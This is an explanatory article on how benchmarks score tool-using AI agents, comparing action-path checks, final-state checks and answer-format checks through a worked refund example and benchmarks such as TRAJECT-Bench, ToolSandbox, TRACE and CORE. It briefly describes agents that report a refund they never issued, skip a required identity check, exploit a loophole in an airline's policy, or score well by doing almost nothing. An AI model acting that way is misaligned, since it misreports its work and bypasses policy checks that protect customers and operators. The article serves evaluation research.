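# Scoring tool-using AI agents by their sequence of actions or by the form of their final answer

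## What an agent's run leaves behind and what can be scored

A tool-using agent is a language model that can operate other software as well as write text. It might look up a customer, change a booking or edit a file, and it normally finishes with a written reply. Researchers and companies measure such agents with benchmarks, which are collections of tasks with a rule for deciding whether an attempt passed. A system that only answers questions can be scored only on its answer. An agent's attempt produces much more than an answer, so the benchmark's writers have to choose which part to score. Some score the sequence of actions. Others ignore the actions and check whether the final text has a required form, and often whether it gives the right value in that form. The two approaches can produce different results for the same attempt, and the mistakes of each are fairly easy to predict from what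 it scores.

### Tool calls and the state they change

An agent acts by writing messages called tool calls. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* describes how this works. The application that hosts the model gives it a list of tools. Each tool is a function with a name and a description, and might get the weather or issue a refund. To use one, the model writes a tool call that names the tool and supplies its arguments, which are the values the function needs to run, such as "Paris" for a weather tool. The application, not the model, runs the function and sends the output back as the call's result. The model then makes another call or writes its final reply.

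Tools come with a schema, a machine-readable description of the arguments they take. OpenAI offers a "strict mode" that makes the model's calls fit the schema reliably, but a call that fits can still contain the wrong values. If a customer wants a refund for order 4417, a call that refunds order 4471 also fits the schema. Calls can also fail. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, lets a result include an error flag and a message (for example, that a date is in the wrong format) so that the model can correct the argument and retry. A good run may therefore contain a failed call or two, which can affect its score under any rule that compares calls one by one.

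The environment is the software the tools act on, such as a shop's database, a website or a file system. Its state is whatever it contains at a given moment. According to *A Matter of TASTE* (Keren, Calderon and colleagues, 2026), a tool call may modify that state or return an observation to the agent. Looking up an order leaves the database unchanged, while issuing a refund adds a record that remains after the conversation ends.

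### What remains after a run

A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, from the request to the final text. It leaves three kinds of evidence. The path is the ordered list of tool calls, with their arguments and the state changes they caused. The final state is the condition of the environment when the run ends. The final text is the reply that the user, or the user's program, receives.

Scores on any two of these can differ. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing agents, describes an agent that ends its run by telling the user it has booked a flight, which is true only if the database contains a reservation. Scores on the path and the final state can differ because several sequences of calls can leave the database in the same state. *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* (2026) gives this as the reason a number of benchmarks check the end state and the final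 reply instead of matching paths.

For some tasks, the final state of the database shows little about whether the agent succeeded. If a shop manager asks how many orders are still unpaid, the agent should read the database without changing it, so the answer appears only in the agent's reply. Checking the final state can't distinguish a right answer from a wrong one, although it would still reveal that an agent had deleted an order along the way.

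### The scoring rules

Path-based scoring uses only the agent's path and ignores its final text. In the simplest version, a benchmark's designers record one sequence of calls as a correct solution, the reference path, and a program compares the agent's calls with it. The comparison can require the same tools, arguments and order, or it can give partial credit. *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (Mohammadi, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists separate measures for choosing the right tool, for naming the right parameters and for edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one sequence into another. Designers can also replace the single reference path with a description of every permitted path, if they are willing to write one.

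Anthropic advises against checking for a fixed sequence of tool calls because agents regularly find valid approaches that the test's designers did not anticipate. It considers grading what the agent produced to be often better. That seems right when the choice of steps is a matter of preference, but the advice needs an exception when a policy prescribes some of them. Anthropic's own sample task for a refund agent includes a list of required calls.

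Output-format scoring uses only the final text and covers two tests that are easy to confuse. A test of form alone checks whether the text parses, meaning that a program can read it under the rules of a notation, usually JSON, which writes data as named fields with values. This test can also require certain field names and types, but it doesn't check whether the answer is right, so a made-up number in the right field passes. In a test of a value in a set form, a program extracts the value from an agreed place and compares it with the expected one. If the extraction fails because the format is wrong, a right answer gets the same score as a wrong one.

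The database tasks in *AgentBench* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2023), a collection of eight environments for testing language models as agents, are scored strictly on format but leniently on numbers. The instructions require a line that begins "Final Answer:" followed by a list, and they state that a response matching none of the prescribed patterns fails immediately. If the format is right, the scoring treats 5, "5.0" and "+5" as the same value. *LoWAgent* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for agents that use websites, is less strict about format. Its program first standardizes characters and numerals, then accepts any answer that contains an expected value and none of the explicitly excluded alternatives. The exclusions are meant to stop an agent from hedging by naming several candidates.

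A state check compares the environment after the run with an expected state, regardless of the order of the calls or the wording of the reply. According to Keren and colleagues, the expected state usually comes from executing a correct sequence of calls and keeping the state that results. The check therefore still depends on a reference path, although the agent need not follow it. For tasks that add or change database rows, Liu and colleagues compare a hash of the whole table, a short fingerprint of its contents, with the hash that the correct operation produces. *LoWAgent* checks for particular records and, where a task implies that nothing else should change, also verifies that nothing else did. Without that second check, an agent that refunded the right order and then another one by mistake would pass.

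All of these rules produce false passes, where the benchmark passes a run although the agent did not do the task properly, and false failures, where it fails a run although the agent did. Anthropic reports a false failure from a benchmark on reproducing published research, where the grader penalised the answer 96.12 because the expected answer began 96.124991. To identify either error, somebody has to judge the work without using the rule, normally by checking the run against the request and the policy. False passes raise a benchmark's score and false failures lower it, so the score can look believable even when many verdicts are wrong.

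### One refund, four runs

Suppose an online shop gives an agent three tools. `verify_identity` takes a customer number and a postcode and reports whether they match. `get_order` returns the contents and price of an order. `issue_refund` takes an order number and an amount and writes a row to a table of refunds. The shop's policy requires an identity check before any refund but otherwise allows the steps in any sequence. A customer asks for a refund on order 4417, a kettle that cost 38.50 euros, and wants the amount given as JSON in the form `{"refund_amount": 38.50}`.

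The benchmark's reference path is `verify_identity`, `get_order`, `issue_refund`, and the path rule requires those calls in that order, with the right arguments. The state check requires one new row in the refunds table, for order 4417 and 38.50 euros, and no other change. The form test requires the final answer to be JSON with a numeric field called `refund_amount`, and the value test also requires that number to be 38.50.

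In run A, the agent follows the reference path and replies with the correct JSON. In run B, it looks up the order, issues the refund and replies with the correct JSON, but never checks the customer's identity. In run C, it checks the identity, looks up the order and replies with the correct JSON without issuing the refund. In run D, it looks up the order before checking the identity, issues the refund, and replies with the sentence "I have refunded 38.50 euros for your kettle."

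| Run | Path against the reference | State check | Form alone | Value in set form | Task properly done? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | pass | pass | pass | pass | yes |
| B | fail | false pass | false pass | false pass | no |
| C | fail | fail | false pass | false pass | no |
| D, if a person reads the reply | false failure | pass | false failure | false failure | yes |
| D, if a program reads the reply | fail | false pass | fail | fail | no |

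Run C is the simplest of the faulty runs. The order record contained the kettle's price, so the agent could write the correct amount without issuing the refund. Both output tests pass the run, but the customer is still waiting for the money.

Run B is harder to catch because it leaves the same database as run A. The identity check only reads data, so skipping it changes nothing that the state check inspects. (If the shop logged identity checks in the same database, a state check that covered the log would detect the omission.) Requiring both the state check and the value test does not help, since run B passes both. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) makes this point about benchmarks that look at the final database and the agent's final message, which do not test whether the agent followed required steps such as confirmations or mandatory tools.

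A path rule does catch run B, but its exact wording matters. Anthropic's sample refund task requires three calls (an identity check, a refund of at most 100 and a confirmation) and also checks that the refund went through. A program that ignored the order of these calls would pass an agent that paid the refund before checking the customer's identity. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) introduces a stricter benchmark, SafeActBench, which requires the agent to establish the relevant evidence before the consequential call. The evidence must also concern the right entity, so verifying another customer's identity would not count.

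Whether run D should pass depends on who reads the reply. Suppose the customer is a person. The agent moved the money, followed the policy, and told her the amount in a sentence. She asked for JSON, so a strict task author might still count the format against the agent, but few people would say that the refund had failed. Now suppose the customer is a company whose bookkeeping program sends the request and reads the answer. The program looks for a field called `refund_amount`, finds a sentence, and either stops with an error or records nothing. The agent has then failed at part of the job, so the state check's pass, which was right for the person, is wrong here. The path rule's fail is now correct, but only by accident, because it was based on the harmless order of the first two calls and the rule did not check the reply. A task author can remove most of this ambiguity by stating in the task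 description who or what will read the reply.

The path rule also has a flaw, though none of the four runs shows it. It only checks whether the calls match the reference, so run A would still pass if it had reported 83.50 euros or ended with an empty reply.

### How benchmarks came to use each kind of evidence

Scoring the text of an agent's answer came from question answering. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of tasks on working copies of websites, took exact matching from that literature and added a looser test for required phrases and an LLM judge, a language model that decides whether two answers mean the same. It also criticised earlier benchmarks for comparing the text of an agent's actions with a reference sequence, which disregards alternative solutions. For tasks that change a site, it uses programs that inspect the site's databases and pages. AgentBench, from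 the same year, also scored questions by their answers and database edits by the resulting table. *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* scored the calls by parsing each one into a syntax tree, a structured form that a program can check, and later added multi-step tasks in which state carries over. τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, checked the final database and searched the agent's replies for required words. *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes this development as a progression from correct calls to end-to-end success. That is broadly fair, although the dates overlap, since Mind2Web, which it lists as scored by matching trajectories, also appeared in 2023. Some benchmarks still score the path. SafeActBench, published in October 2026, examined the calls to see what an agent had established before it acted, while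 *LoWAgent*, from the same month, scored answers and database records.

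## TRAJECT-Bench: comparing an agent's calls with one recorded solution

*TRAJECT-Bench* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) is one of the benchmarks that still score an agent's sequence of actions. It measures how closely the agent's tool calls match one recorded solution for each task. The aim is to find out why agents fail, because a wrong final answer doesn't show whether, for example, the agent picked the wrong tool or gave the right tool bad arguments. The benchmark also scores the final answers of the same runs, so the results show how often the two scores disagree.

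### How the tasks are built

The benchmark has 1,228 tools from RapidAPI, a marketplace of web services, in ten domains such as travel, finance and music. He and colleagues ran each tool and dropped those that returned errors or nothing useful. They also removed duplicates, for example keeping one flight-search service where several did the same job. Comparing an agent's calls with a single recorded solution is only fair if the agent can't get the same result from a different tool.

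In the parallel tasks, no call depends on another. A language model receives a type of task and a list of tools, and writes a set of calls with all their arguments, usually for three to ten or more tools. It then writes two requests to fit that set. The direct request states what the agent needs to do, such as sorting hotels by review score. The indirect request hints at the same thing by asking for hotels with a "good record".

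In the sequential tasks, each call after the first needs the output of an earlier one. To build these tasks, He and colleagues drew a graph of which tools can use the output of which others, chose chains through it by hand, and had a model fill in the details and write the request. One chain finds a country's radio stations, takes a music genre from them, searches Spotify for an artist in that genre and fetches the artist's profile. The benchmark has 2,000 direct, 2,000 indirect and 1,870 sequential requests.

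The path therefore exists before the request. Automatic checks and human reviewers went over both, but some reference paths are still odd. One seven-step education chain takes a term from the title of a TED talk, looks it up in a slang dictionary, translates it into Turkish, and then looks up the Turkish meaning there too. No agent would do this unless the request spelled it out. In one of the published example paths, the recorded output of a hotel-review call is an error message, yet an agent has to call that tool to match the reference.

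### What the measures count

Exact match is 1 if the agent called exactly the tools in the reference path and 0 otherwise. It compares only tool names. Inclusion is the share of the reference tools that the agent called, so extra calls don't lower it. A separate measure, tool usage, checks whether the arguments match. Order counts only in the sequential tasks.

The refund for order 4417 has three reference calls. An agent that calls the right three tools but refunds order 4471 gets an exact match and full inclusion, and only the tool-usage measure reflects the mistake. An agent that refunds the right order and also looks up the customer's previous purchases gets full inclusion but not an exact match.

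When no reference exists, TRAJECT-Bench uses an LLM judge (Claude 4 by default) to rate how well a path could solve the request. Another LLM judge compares each final answer with the expected one, which gives the accuracy figures below.

### Where path and answer scores separate

All the models in this table date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones have since replaced them.

| Model | Direct: exact match | Direct: accuracy | Indirect: exact match | Indirect: accuracy | Sequential: exact match | Sequential: accuracy |
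| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.851 | 0.911 | 0.442 | 0.498 | 0.807 | 0.848 |
| Claude 4 | 0.846 | 0.905 | 0.445 | 0.517 | 0.819 | 0.813 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.833 | 0.889 | 0.439 | 0.458 | 0.825 | 0.823 |
| o4-mini | 0.823 | 0.863 | 0.376 | 0.472 | 0.789 | 0.761 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.817 | 0.834 | 0.155 | 0.380 | 0.693 | 0.677 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.815 | 0.902 | 0.321 | 0.448 | 0.821 | 0.833 |
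| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.714 | 0.782 | 0.216 | 0.263 | 0.613 | 0.652 |
| Claude 3.7 | 0.676 | 0.714 | 0.135 | 0.246 | 0.583 | 0.573 |

Indirect wording roughly halves the exact-match scores of the best models and lowers the others' scores by more. Scores also fall as paths get longer, most steeply between three and five tools. Claude 4 and DeepSeek V3.1 declined least, while o4-mini and Kimi K2 dropped sharply beyond seven tools. TRAJECT-Bench describes the move from short to medium paths as the main bottleneck. Some of the decline would occur even if agents got no worse at choosing tools, because an exact match requires every choice to be correct. An agent that chose each tool correctly 95% of the time, independently, would match 86% of three-tool paths, 77% of five-tool paths and 60% of ten-tool paths.

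Accuracy is usually higher than exact match, and the gap is widest for GPT-5 mini on indirect requests. In at least 22.5% of those runs, the agent gave an accepted answer after a path that failed exact match. Gemini 2.5 Flash beats GPT-5 mini on exact match but scores clearly lower on accuracy, so the choice of score also changes the ranking. On sequential tasks, exact match is sometimes higher than accuracy. o4-mini matched 78.9% of the paths but got only 76.1% of the answers right, so some runs used the right tools and still ended with a wrong answer. This isn't surprising, because exact match ignores the arguments in each call.

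### Does a single reference fail good runs?

When an agent's calls don't match the recorded solution but the LLM judge accepts its answer, the path rule may have wrongly failed a valid solution. The model may also have known the answer from memory, or the judge may have accepted it too easily. The published scores don't separate these cases.

The usual objection to scoring against a single reference is that valid alternatives fail. In *Beyond the Final Answer*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) examined GTA, a benchmark with one reference path per request, and found that an agent could solve some requests by several valid paths. They argue that writing down every valid path would take too much work.

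This probably does little damage to the direct requests in TRAJECT-Bench, which spell out the work and leave few duplicate tools to choose from. The scores point the same way. Claude 4 had an exact match in 84.6% of runs and an average inclusion of 85.5%. Since every matched run has an inclusion of 1, the failed runs must have contained only about 6% of the reference tools on average. An agent that took a sensible alternative route would normally share more tools with the reference than that. (The figure is rough. A few entries in the published tables put inclusion slightly below exact match, which the definitions rule out.)

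Indirect requests are more of a problem. The same calculation gives an overlap of about 40% for Claude 4's failed runs, so partial matches are common, and a hint can fit more than one tool. TRAJECT-Bench lists confusion between Spotify's search and YouTube Music's search as a typical error. Choosing YouTube Music is a mistake if the user wanted Spotify, but either might do if she only wanted to find a song. The paper also counts redundant calls as failures, such as fetching every airport code to answer a question about Zurich, although such calls waste time and don't necessarily make the answer wrong.

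In another experiment, He and colleagues gave the agent only 20 tools, chosen by a search program. For indirect requests, one search program found only 58% of the reference tools, so an exact match was usually impossible. Claude 4's exact-match score fell to 3.3%, but its accuracy was 27.7%. Agents evidently reached many accepted answers without using the recorded set of tools. It is less clear whether their paths were good, because the judge that rates paths gave them an average of 0.355, compared with 8.549 for Claude 4's paths on direct requests.

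TRAJECT-Bench presents this judge as a good substitute for exact match because the two scores rise and fall together. That agreement would be some evidence that the recorded solution is a fair reference, since the judge is meant for cases without one. But the comparison uses averages, which can be similar even when the two scores disagree about many individual runs.

### Accepting every valid order

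One way to answer the objection is to keep the recorded set of tools but accept any order that works. In *Multi-Mission Tool Bench*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025) first mark by hand which tools need the output of others. A program then finds the tools whose inputs are available, tries every way of calling them singly or together, and repeats this until it has used every tool. The result is a decision tree in which each branch is a valid path.

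Their example is a request for a presentation about the year's most popular film. The agent has to create a file, fetch the film ranking, fetch details of the top film and fill the slides. The details depend on the ranking, and filling the slides depends on both the file and the details. That leaves five valid paths:

| Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| create file | ranking | details | fill slides |
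| ranking | create file | details | fill slides |
| ranking | details | create file | fill slides |
| ranking | create file and details together | fill slides | |
| create file and ranking together | details | fill slides | |

The program prunes the tree as the agent works. If the agent starts with the ranking, the program removes the first and last paths. If the agent then creates the file on its own, only the second path remains. If a call fits no remaining path, the comparison ends and the run fails. The benchmark separately reports how often agents take one of the shortest paths, here the two with three steps. On tasks that needed several tools, GPT-4o did so 41.1% of the time and o1 39.4%. Both are 2024 models that newer ones have replaced.

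A tree solves the problem of order exactly, but no other problem. Every branch contains the same tools as the recorded answer, so an agent still fails if it uses a different tool or makes a harmless extra lookup. By the same rule, a call with a badly formatted date would presumably also count as a failure, even if the agent corrects it on the next try. TRAJECT-Bench already ignores order in its parallel tasks, so a tree would help mainly with tasks that mix dependent and independent calls, which He and colleagues left for later work.

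### Required and forbidden events

A benchmark can also stop prescribing whole paths and list only the events that matter. Lu, Holleis and colleagues (2024), in *ToolSandbox*, call the required events milestones and the forbidden ones minefields. In one of their tasks, a user wants to send a text message while the phone's cellular service is off. There are four milestones:

1. The settings database shows that cellular service is on.
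2. The agent has searched the contacts with the right arguments, before or after the first milestone.
3. The agent has called the message tool with the right arguments, after both of these.
4. The message database contains a message to exactly the right number, with roughly the right text.

The list mixes path-based scoring with state checks. An agent may try to send the message, get an error, turn on the service and try again, and the failed call doesn't lower its score. A program compares every turn of the conversation with every milestone and gives each pair a similarity between 0 and 1. It then looks for the assignment of turns to milestones that has the highest average similarity and keeps the required order. If the run triggers any minefield, the score becomes 0. In one task, the agent has no way to learn the current time, so any call to the tool that subtracts one time from another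 must contain an invented value. GPT-4 made such a call and scored 0.

In the refund example, a designer could require the identity check before the refund but allow the order lookup at any point. Run D, which looked up the order first, would then pass on its actions. Run B, which skipped the identity check, would miss a milestone. But because the milestone score is an average, run B would still get credit for the refund, so a shop that considers the check mandatory would have to require a full score.

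Preparing scenarios with milestones is labour-intensive. Lu and colleagues had two experts prepare 1,032 scenarios, with one writing each task and the other playing the agent to test its milestones. Lu and colleagues say that this requires deep knowledge of the tools and many rounds of revision, which makes the method hard to scale.

Another weakness of forbidden events is that an agent can avoid them by doing very little. On tasks that the available tools could not complete, Mistral 7B scored 76.8 and GPT-4o scored 42.0, although their overall averages were 29.8 and 73.0. (Newer models have replaced both.) Mistral 7B often failed to recognise when it should call a tool, and Lu and colleagues describe its high score as a side effect of this failure.

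### Judging each step without a reference

TRACE, a method from Kim and colleagues, scores an agent's run without a reference path. It is for agents that write a short "thought" before each call. TRACE stores every call, with its input and output, in an "evidence bank", which an LLM judge uses to score the run in three ways.

For hallucination, the judge checks whether each thought follows from the evidence gathered in earlier steps. Facts from the model's memory count as hallucinations even if they are true. For efficiency, once the agent has answered correctly, the judge picks the smallest set of gathered evidence that supports the answer. If the agent gathered four pieces of evidence and three were enough, its efficiency is 0.75. The judge doesn't look for the shortest path any agent could have taken, which would be much harder. Adaptivity applies only when a tool fails, and measures whether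 the agent acknowledges the failure and tries a sensible alternative in its next step.

To test the judge, Kim and colleagues rearranged the reference paths from GTA into several valid orders. They inserted unnecessary steps, unsupported thoughts and reactions to failed tools, and labelled each one. The table gives the percentage of labels each model got right, first as an ordinary judge reading the whole run and then with TRACE.

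| Judge model | Efficiency: ordinary | Efficiency: TRACE | Hallucination: ordinary | Hallucination: TRACE | Adaptivity: ordinary | Adaptivity: TRACE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.08 | 94.64 | 89.68 | 95.21 | 98.83 | 99.63 |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.45 | 94.24 | 94.42 | 95.40 | 97.95 | 97.03 |
| o3-mini | 90.24 | 94.09 | 94.68 | 94.69 | 96.59 | 96.91 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76.55 | 90.03 | 88.95 | 95.97 | 98.23 | 98.30 |
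| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.67 | 70.46 | 89.59 | 93.78 | 78.98 | 85.28 |

These are older models too. The evidence bank helps most with efficiency and hardly at all with adaptivity, except for the smallest model. On a second test set, which covered only efficiency, it slightly lowered Claude Sonnet 4's score, from 86.08 to 85.75.

Kim and colleagues also tested the single-reference problem. They gave the judge only correct and efficient paths that differed in the order of their calls, so an ideal judge would score each one 100. With TRACE, Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 98.68 (standard deviation 1.26). With PIPA, an earlier method that checks whether each step is consistent with the previous ones, it averaged 77.31 (standard deviation 9.96).

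This is good evidence that TRACE doesn't penalize reordering. But reordering is an easy case that a decision tree handles without a judge. The test doesn't include the harder case, where an agent solves the task with different tools. Kim and colleagues also planted the faults in the main test, and these may be easier to spot than the mistakes agents make on their own.

TRACE does reveal differences between models that accuracy doesn't. GPT-4.1 and o3-mini were almost equally accurate on GTA, at 52.8% and 52.6%, but their average adaptivity scores were 0.81 and 0.63. As with ToolSandbox, though, inactive agents can score well. Mistral 7B got almost nothing right (1.5%) but had a nearly perfect hallucination score, because it stopped when it decided it couldn't continue.

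A more serious problem for the refund shop is that some steps establish permission to act rather than provide evidence for the answer. The agent can work out the amount of 38.50 euros without checking the customer's identity, so a judge that followed the efficiency definition literally would count the check as waste. Run B would then score higher than run A for leaving out a step that the policy requires.

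### Human agreement and laboratory advice

Judging paths freely also assumes that people broadly agree on what makes a good path. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) had at least two people assess each of 106 runs by Fara-7B, a small model that operates websites. The assessors judged the outcome by whether the agent had achieved the user's goal. They also rated the process, meaning how well the agent had worked, without blaming it for obstacles such as a login page it had no password for.

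The assessors agreed less about the process than about outcomes. Rosset and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.57 for outcomes and 0.45 for yes-or-no verdicts on the process. When the assessors instead scored the process from 0 to 1, with 0.8 as the pass mark, kappa was 0.36. The pass mark explains part of this drop, since two people who give 0.75 and 0.85 nearly agree but end up with opposite verdicts.

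The sample is small and covers only one agent, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but its direction seems plausible. One assessor described a search for the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions. The agent set the right filters and sorted by price, which inclined the assessor to trust it, but the car it chose was not the cheapest listed. This kind of disagreement matters for LLM judges of path quality, because they have no firmer human standard to copy. It matters much less for a rule that the agent must check the customer's identity before paying, because people can settle that by reading the calls.

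Published advice from AI companies mostly favours grading results, at least for complicated tasks. Anthropic advises against checking for a fixed sequence of calls. It describes a flight-booking task in which Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy. The run failed the test as written, although Anthropic considers the solution better for the customer. The airline might prefer a test that fails such an agent. Anthropic also recommends partial credit for a support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but doesn't complete the refund. A grader must check the steps to give that credit.

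OpenAI's developer documentation argues for grading the record of a run because it shows more about why an agent succeeded or failed. The argument for TRAJECT-Bench is essentially the same, and it supports using path scores to diagnose failures more strongly than using them to decide which agents pass.

In *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, Mullen and Gunderman (2026) of Google recommend strict checks on tool calls for simple tasks with one best solution. For more complex tasks, where an agent might take an unexpected but correct path, they recommend looser checks of the outcome, for example by an LLM judge. In their sample test, the agent is asked for the weather in Mountain View and passes only if it calls the web-search tool, so an agent that answers from memory fails.

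## CORE: scoring against all permitted paths

For longer tasks, a designer can check an agent's steps without failing unexpected but acceptable solutions, provided someone writes down every path the task permits. *CORE* (Michelakis, Hadjiyiannis and Stamoulis, 2025) represents each task as a diagram of permitted actions and computes five scores from the path an agent's calls take through it.

CORE argues that checking only the final state can miss harm in two ways. First, an agent may transfer money to the wrong account and then reverse the transfer. The final balance is right, but a network failure between the two calls would have left the money in the wrong place. Second, the environment may record too little. If a moisture sensor reports only whether a plant has been watered, the final state won't show that an agent over-watered it.

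### How a task becomes an automaton

The diagram is a deterministic finite automaton, which consists of states joined by arrows. Each arrow stands for an action, and no state has two arrows for the same action, so a sequence of actions can follow only one path. In CORE, an action is a tool call with its arguments, so refunding order 4417 and refunding order 4471 are different actions. A nearly correct argument earns no partial credit.

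An automaton for the refund on order 4417 needs three states:

| State | `verify_identity` | `get_order` | `issue_refund` (4417, 38.50) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Not verified (start) | go to "verified" | stay | no arrow |
| Verified | stay | stay | go to "refunded" |
| Refunded (end) | stay | stay | no arrow |

A call that leads to a new state is a progress step. A call that leaves the state as it was, such as looking up the order, is a self-loop. If the current state has no arrow for a call, CORE counts the call as harmful and stays in the same state. A later correct call can still make progress. "Harmful" therefore means only that the designer drew no arrow for the call. The label covers a call that refunds an unverified customer, but also one with a mistyped order number that the shop's software would reject.

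The formal definition needs a small correction. Michelakis and colleagues define the states as states of the world and treat every read as a self-loop. The identity check is a read, so skipping it would make no difference under that definition. But their own examples treat required reads, such as a compliance check or a scan of a plant, as progress steps. The automaton's states must therefore include facts that the shop's database may not hold, such as whether the agent has checked the customer's identity. CORE can then detect the error in run B, which skips the check but leaves the same database as run A.

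For four of the five scores, CORE first removes the self-loops from the agent's path, a step called condensation. In an abstract example from the paper, the path B, B, A, B, X, D, C becomes A, B, X, C. The first two Bs and the D are removed because they changed nothing. The third B stays because it was a progress step, and X stays because harmful calls are always kept. An agent that looks up the order five times has the same condensed path as one that looks it up once.

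CORE compares the condensed path with a set of reference paths, each of which finishes the task using only progress steps. The refund task has one reference path, `verify_identity` followed by `issue_refund`. A task with five independent steps has 120, one for each possible order.

### The five measures

In the formulas below, m is the number of calls in the agent's condensed path and g is the number in the reference path.

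Path correctness depends on d, the smallest number of edits that turns one path into the other. An edit adds a call, removes one or replaces one.

path correctness = 1 − 2d / (m + g + d)

CORE calculates this for every reference path and keeps the highest result, which is 1 only for an exact match. For example, an agent that correctly does the first k of g steps and then stops scores k/g, and one that does all g steps and adds h harmful calls scores g/(g + h).

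The composite adds a score for order. Kendall's tau (τ) compares the order of every pair of calls that the two paths share. It is 1 if all the pairs are in the same order and −1 if all are reversed.

composite = λ × path correctness + (1 − λ) × (1 + τ)/2

Michelakis and colleagues set λ to 0.5. If the paths share fewer than two calls, the order score, (1 + τ)/2, is 0.5 by convention.

Prefix criticality penalizes early harmful calls more than late ones. The first call has a weight of 1, and each later call has β times the weight of the one before it, where β is between 0 and 1.

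prefix criticality = 1 − (total weight of the harmful calls) / (total weight of all m calls)

Despite the name, a high value is good. A run without harmful calls scores 1.

The harmful-call rate is the number of harmful calls divided by m, or 0 if m is 0.

Efficiency uses the full path, including the self-loops. If the agent made n calls, its efficiency is the length of the longest reference path with no more than n calls, divided by n. If every reference path has more than n calls, efficiency is undefined.

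The four refund runs score as follows, with β at 0.5:

| Run | Path correctness | Composite | Prefix criticality | Harmful-call rate | Efficiency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: follows the reference | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| B: skips the identity check | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C: never issues the refund | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| D: looks up the order first | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |

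Run D, which wrongly failed when scored against a single reference path, now gets full marks for its actions. Run B stands out on the two safety measures. Efficiency is less helpful, since the two bad runs score higher on it than the two good ones. The reference path leaves out the order lookup, so runs A and D appear to waste a call on it. The designer could fix this by making the lookup a required step.

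A harder problem comes from the rule that a harmful call leaves the automaton in the same state. Suppose the agent in run B notices its mistake, checks the customer's identity and issues the refund again. The condensed path is now a harmful refund, the identity check and a permitted refund, so path correctness rises from 0.50 to 0.67. The automaton treats the first refund as if it had never gone through. This is reasonable if the shop's software refused the call, but wrong if it paid, because the customer then has the money twice. *AgentEval* (Gao, 2026) instead checks a refund against both the event log and its lasting effects to determine whether money moved exactly once.

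### One message sent three times

In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a high-priority message from Alice to Bob, and the agent sends the same message three times. The reference path is a single send. The automaton has no arrow for another send after the first, so the second and third count as harmful.

| Measure | By the published formulas | Printed in the paper |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful calls | 2 | 2 |
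| Path correctness | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Composite | 0.42 | not given |
| Prefix criticality (β = 0.5) | 0.571 | 0.571 |
| Harmful-call rate | 0.67 | not given |
| Efficiency | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The printed path correctness is wrong. Removing two sends takes two edits, so the formula gives 1 − 4/(3 + 1 + 2) = 1/3.

The 0.50 probably comes from a variant that Michelakis and colleagues call harm-local refinement, which is meant to avoid penalizing a local mistake too heavily. It creates extra reference paths from the agent's own path by either deleting each harmful call or replacing it with a read that is allowed at that point, then adding any steps still needed to finish the task. In this example, replacing both extra sends with reads gives a reference path of three calls. The agent's path is still two edits away, so the score rises to 1 − 4/(3 + 3 + 2), or 0.50, only because the longer reference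 makes the denominator larger. The same thing happens in the paper's own example, where a path of four calls, one of them harmful, scores 0.75 against the normal reference and 0.778 against the refined one, although both comparisons need one edit.

The example also shows that prefix criticality changes little with repetition. With β at 0.5, the score is 0.667 for two identical messages and 0.571 for three, and it never falls below 0.5, however many Bob gets. Path correctness does better, since k identical messages score 1/k.

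An agent that makes a wrong transfer, reverses it and then makes the right one also has two harmful calls out of three and a path correctness of 1/3. But its harmful calls come first, so its prefix criticality is only 0.143. The measure scores the reversed transfer much lower than the extra messages, even though nobody can unsend those. Early mistakes can spoil what follows, but a call's position is weak evidence of whether anyone can undo it.

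Another of the paper's examples contains two more discrepancies. The agent should check whether a rule is part of the terms of service and, if so, enforce it, but it enforces the rule without checking. The printed path correctness of 0.50 is right. The composite should also be 0.50, but the paper prints 0.25, which is what the formula gives if the order score is 0 instead of 0.5. Efficiency should be undefined, because the agent made one call and the reference path has two, but the paper prints 0.0. The software behind the paper may therefore penalize short runs more than the published definitions do, and some of the main results also suggest this.

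### Eight small models

The experiment used simulated worlds such as a farm, a robotic arm, a bank and a message service. The paper's text gives their number as 14, but its tables list 15. For every task, Michelakis and colleagues supplied an automaton they had checked by hand. They tested two OpenAI models and six small models from Alibaba's Qwen family. All eight date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models have since replaced them. Gao, for instance, was testing qwen3.8-flash in October 2026.

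For comparison, the CORE paper also applied a state check and a response check from the Berkeley leaderboard. The response check tests whether the run contains the minimum calls needed to produce the requested response.

| Model | Calls per run | Harmful calls per run | Path correctness | With refinement | Composite | Efficiency | State check | Response check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
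| o4-mini | 4.3 | 1.39 | 0.812 | 0.858 | 0.834 | 0.748 | 79.8% | 79.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5.0 | 2.05 | 0.715 | 0.755 | 0.744 | 0.675 | 71.7% | 72.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.4 | 1.25 | 0.744 | 0.775 | 0.777 | 0.591 | 80.5% | 70.1% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 5.4 | 1.68 | 0.642 | 0.715 | 0.700 | 0.525 | 71.4% | 69.1% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 4.5 | 1.78 | 0.585 | 0.622 | 0.674 | 0.446 | 67.4% | 61.6% |
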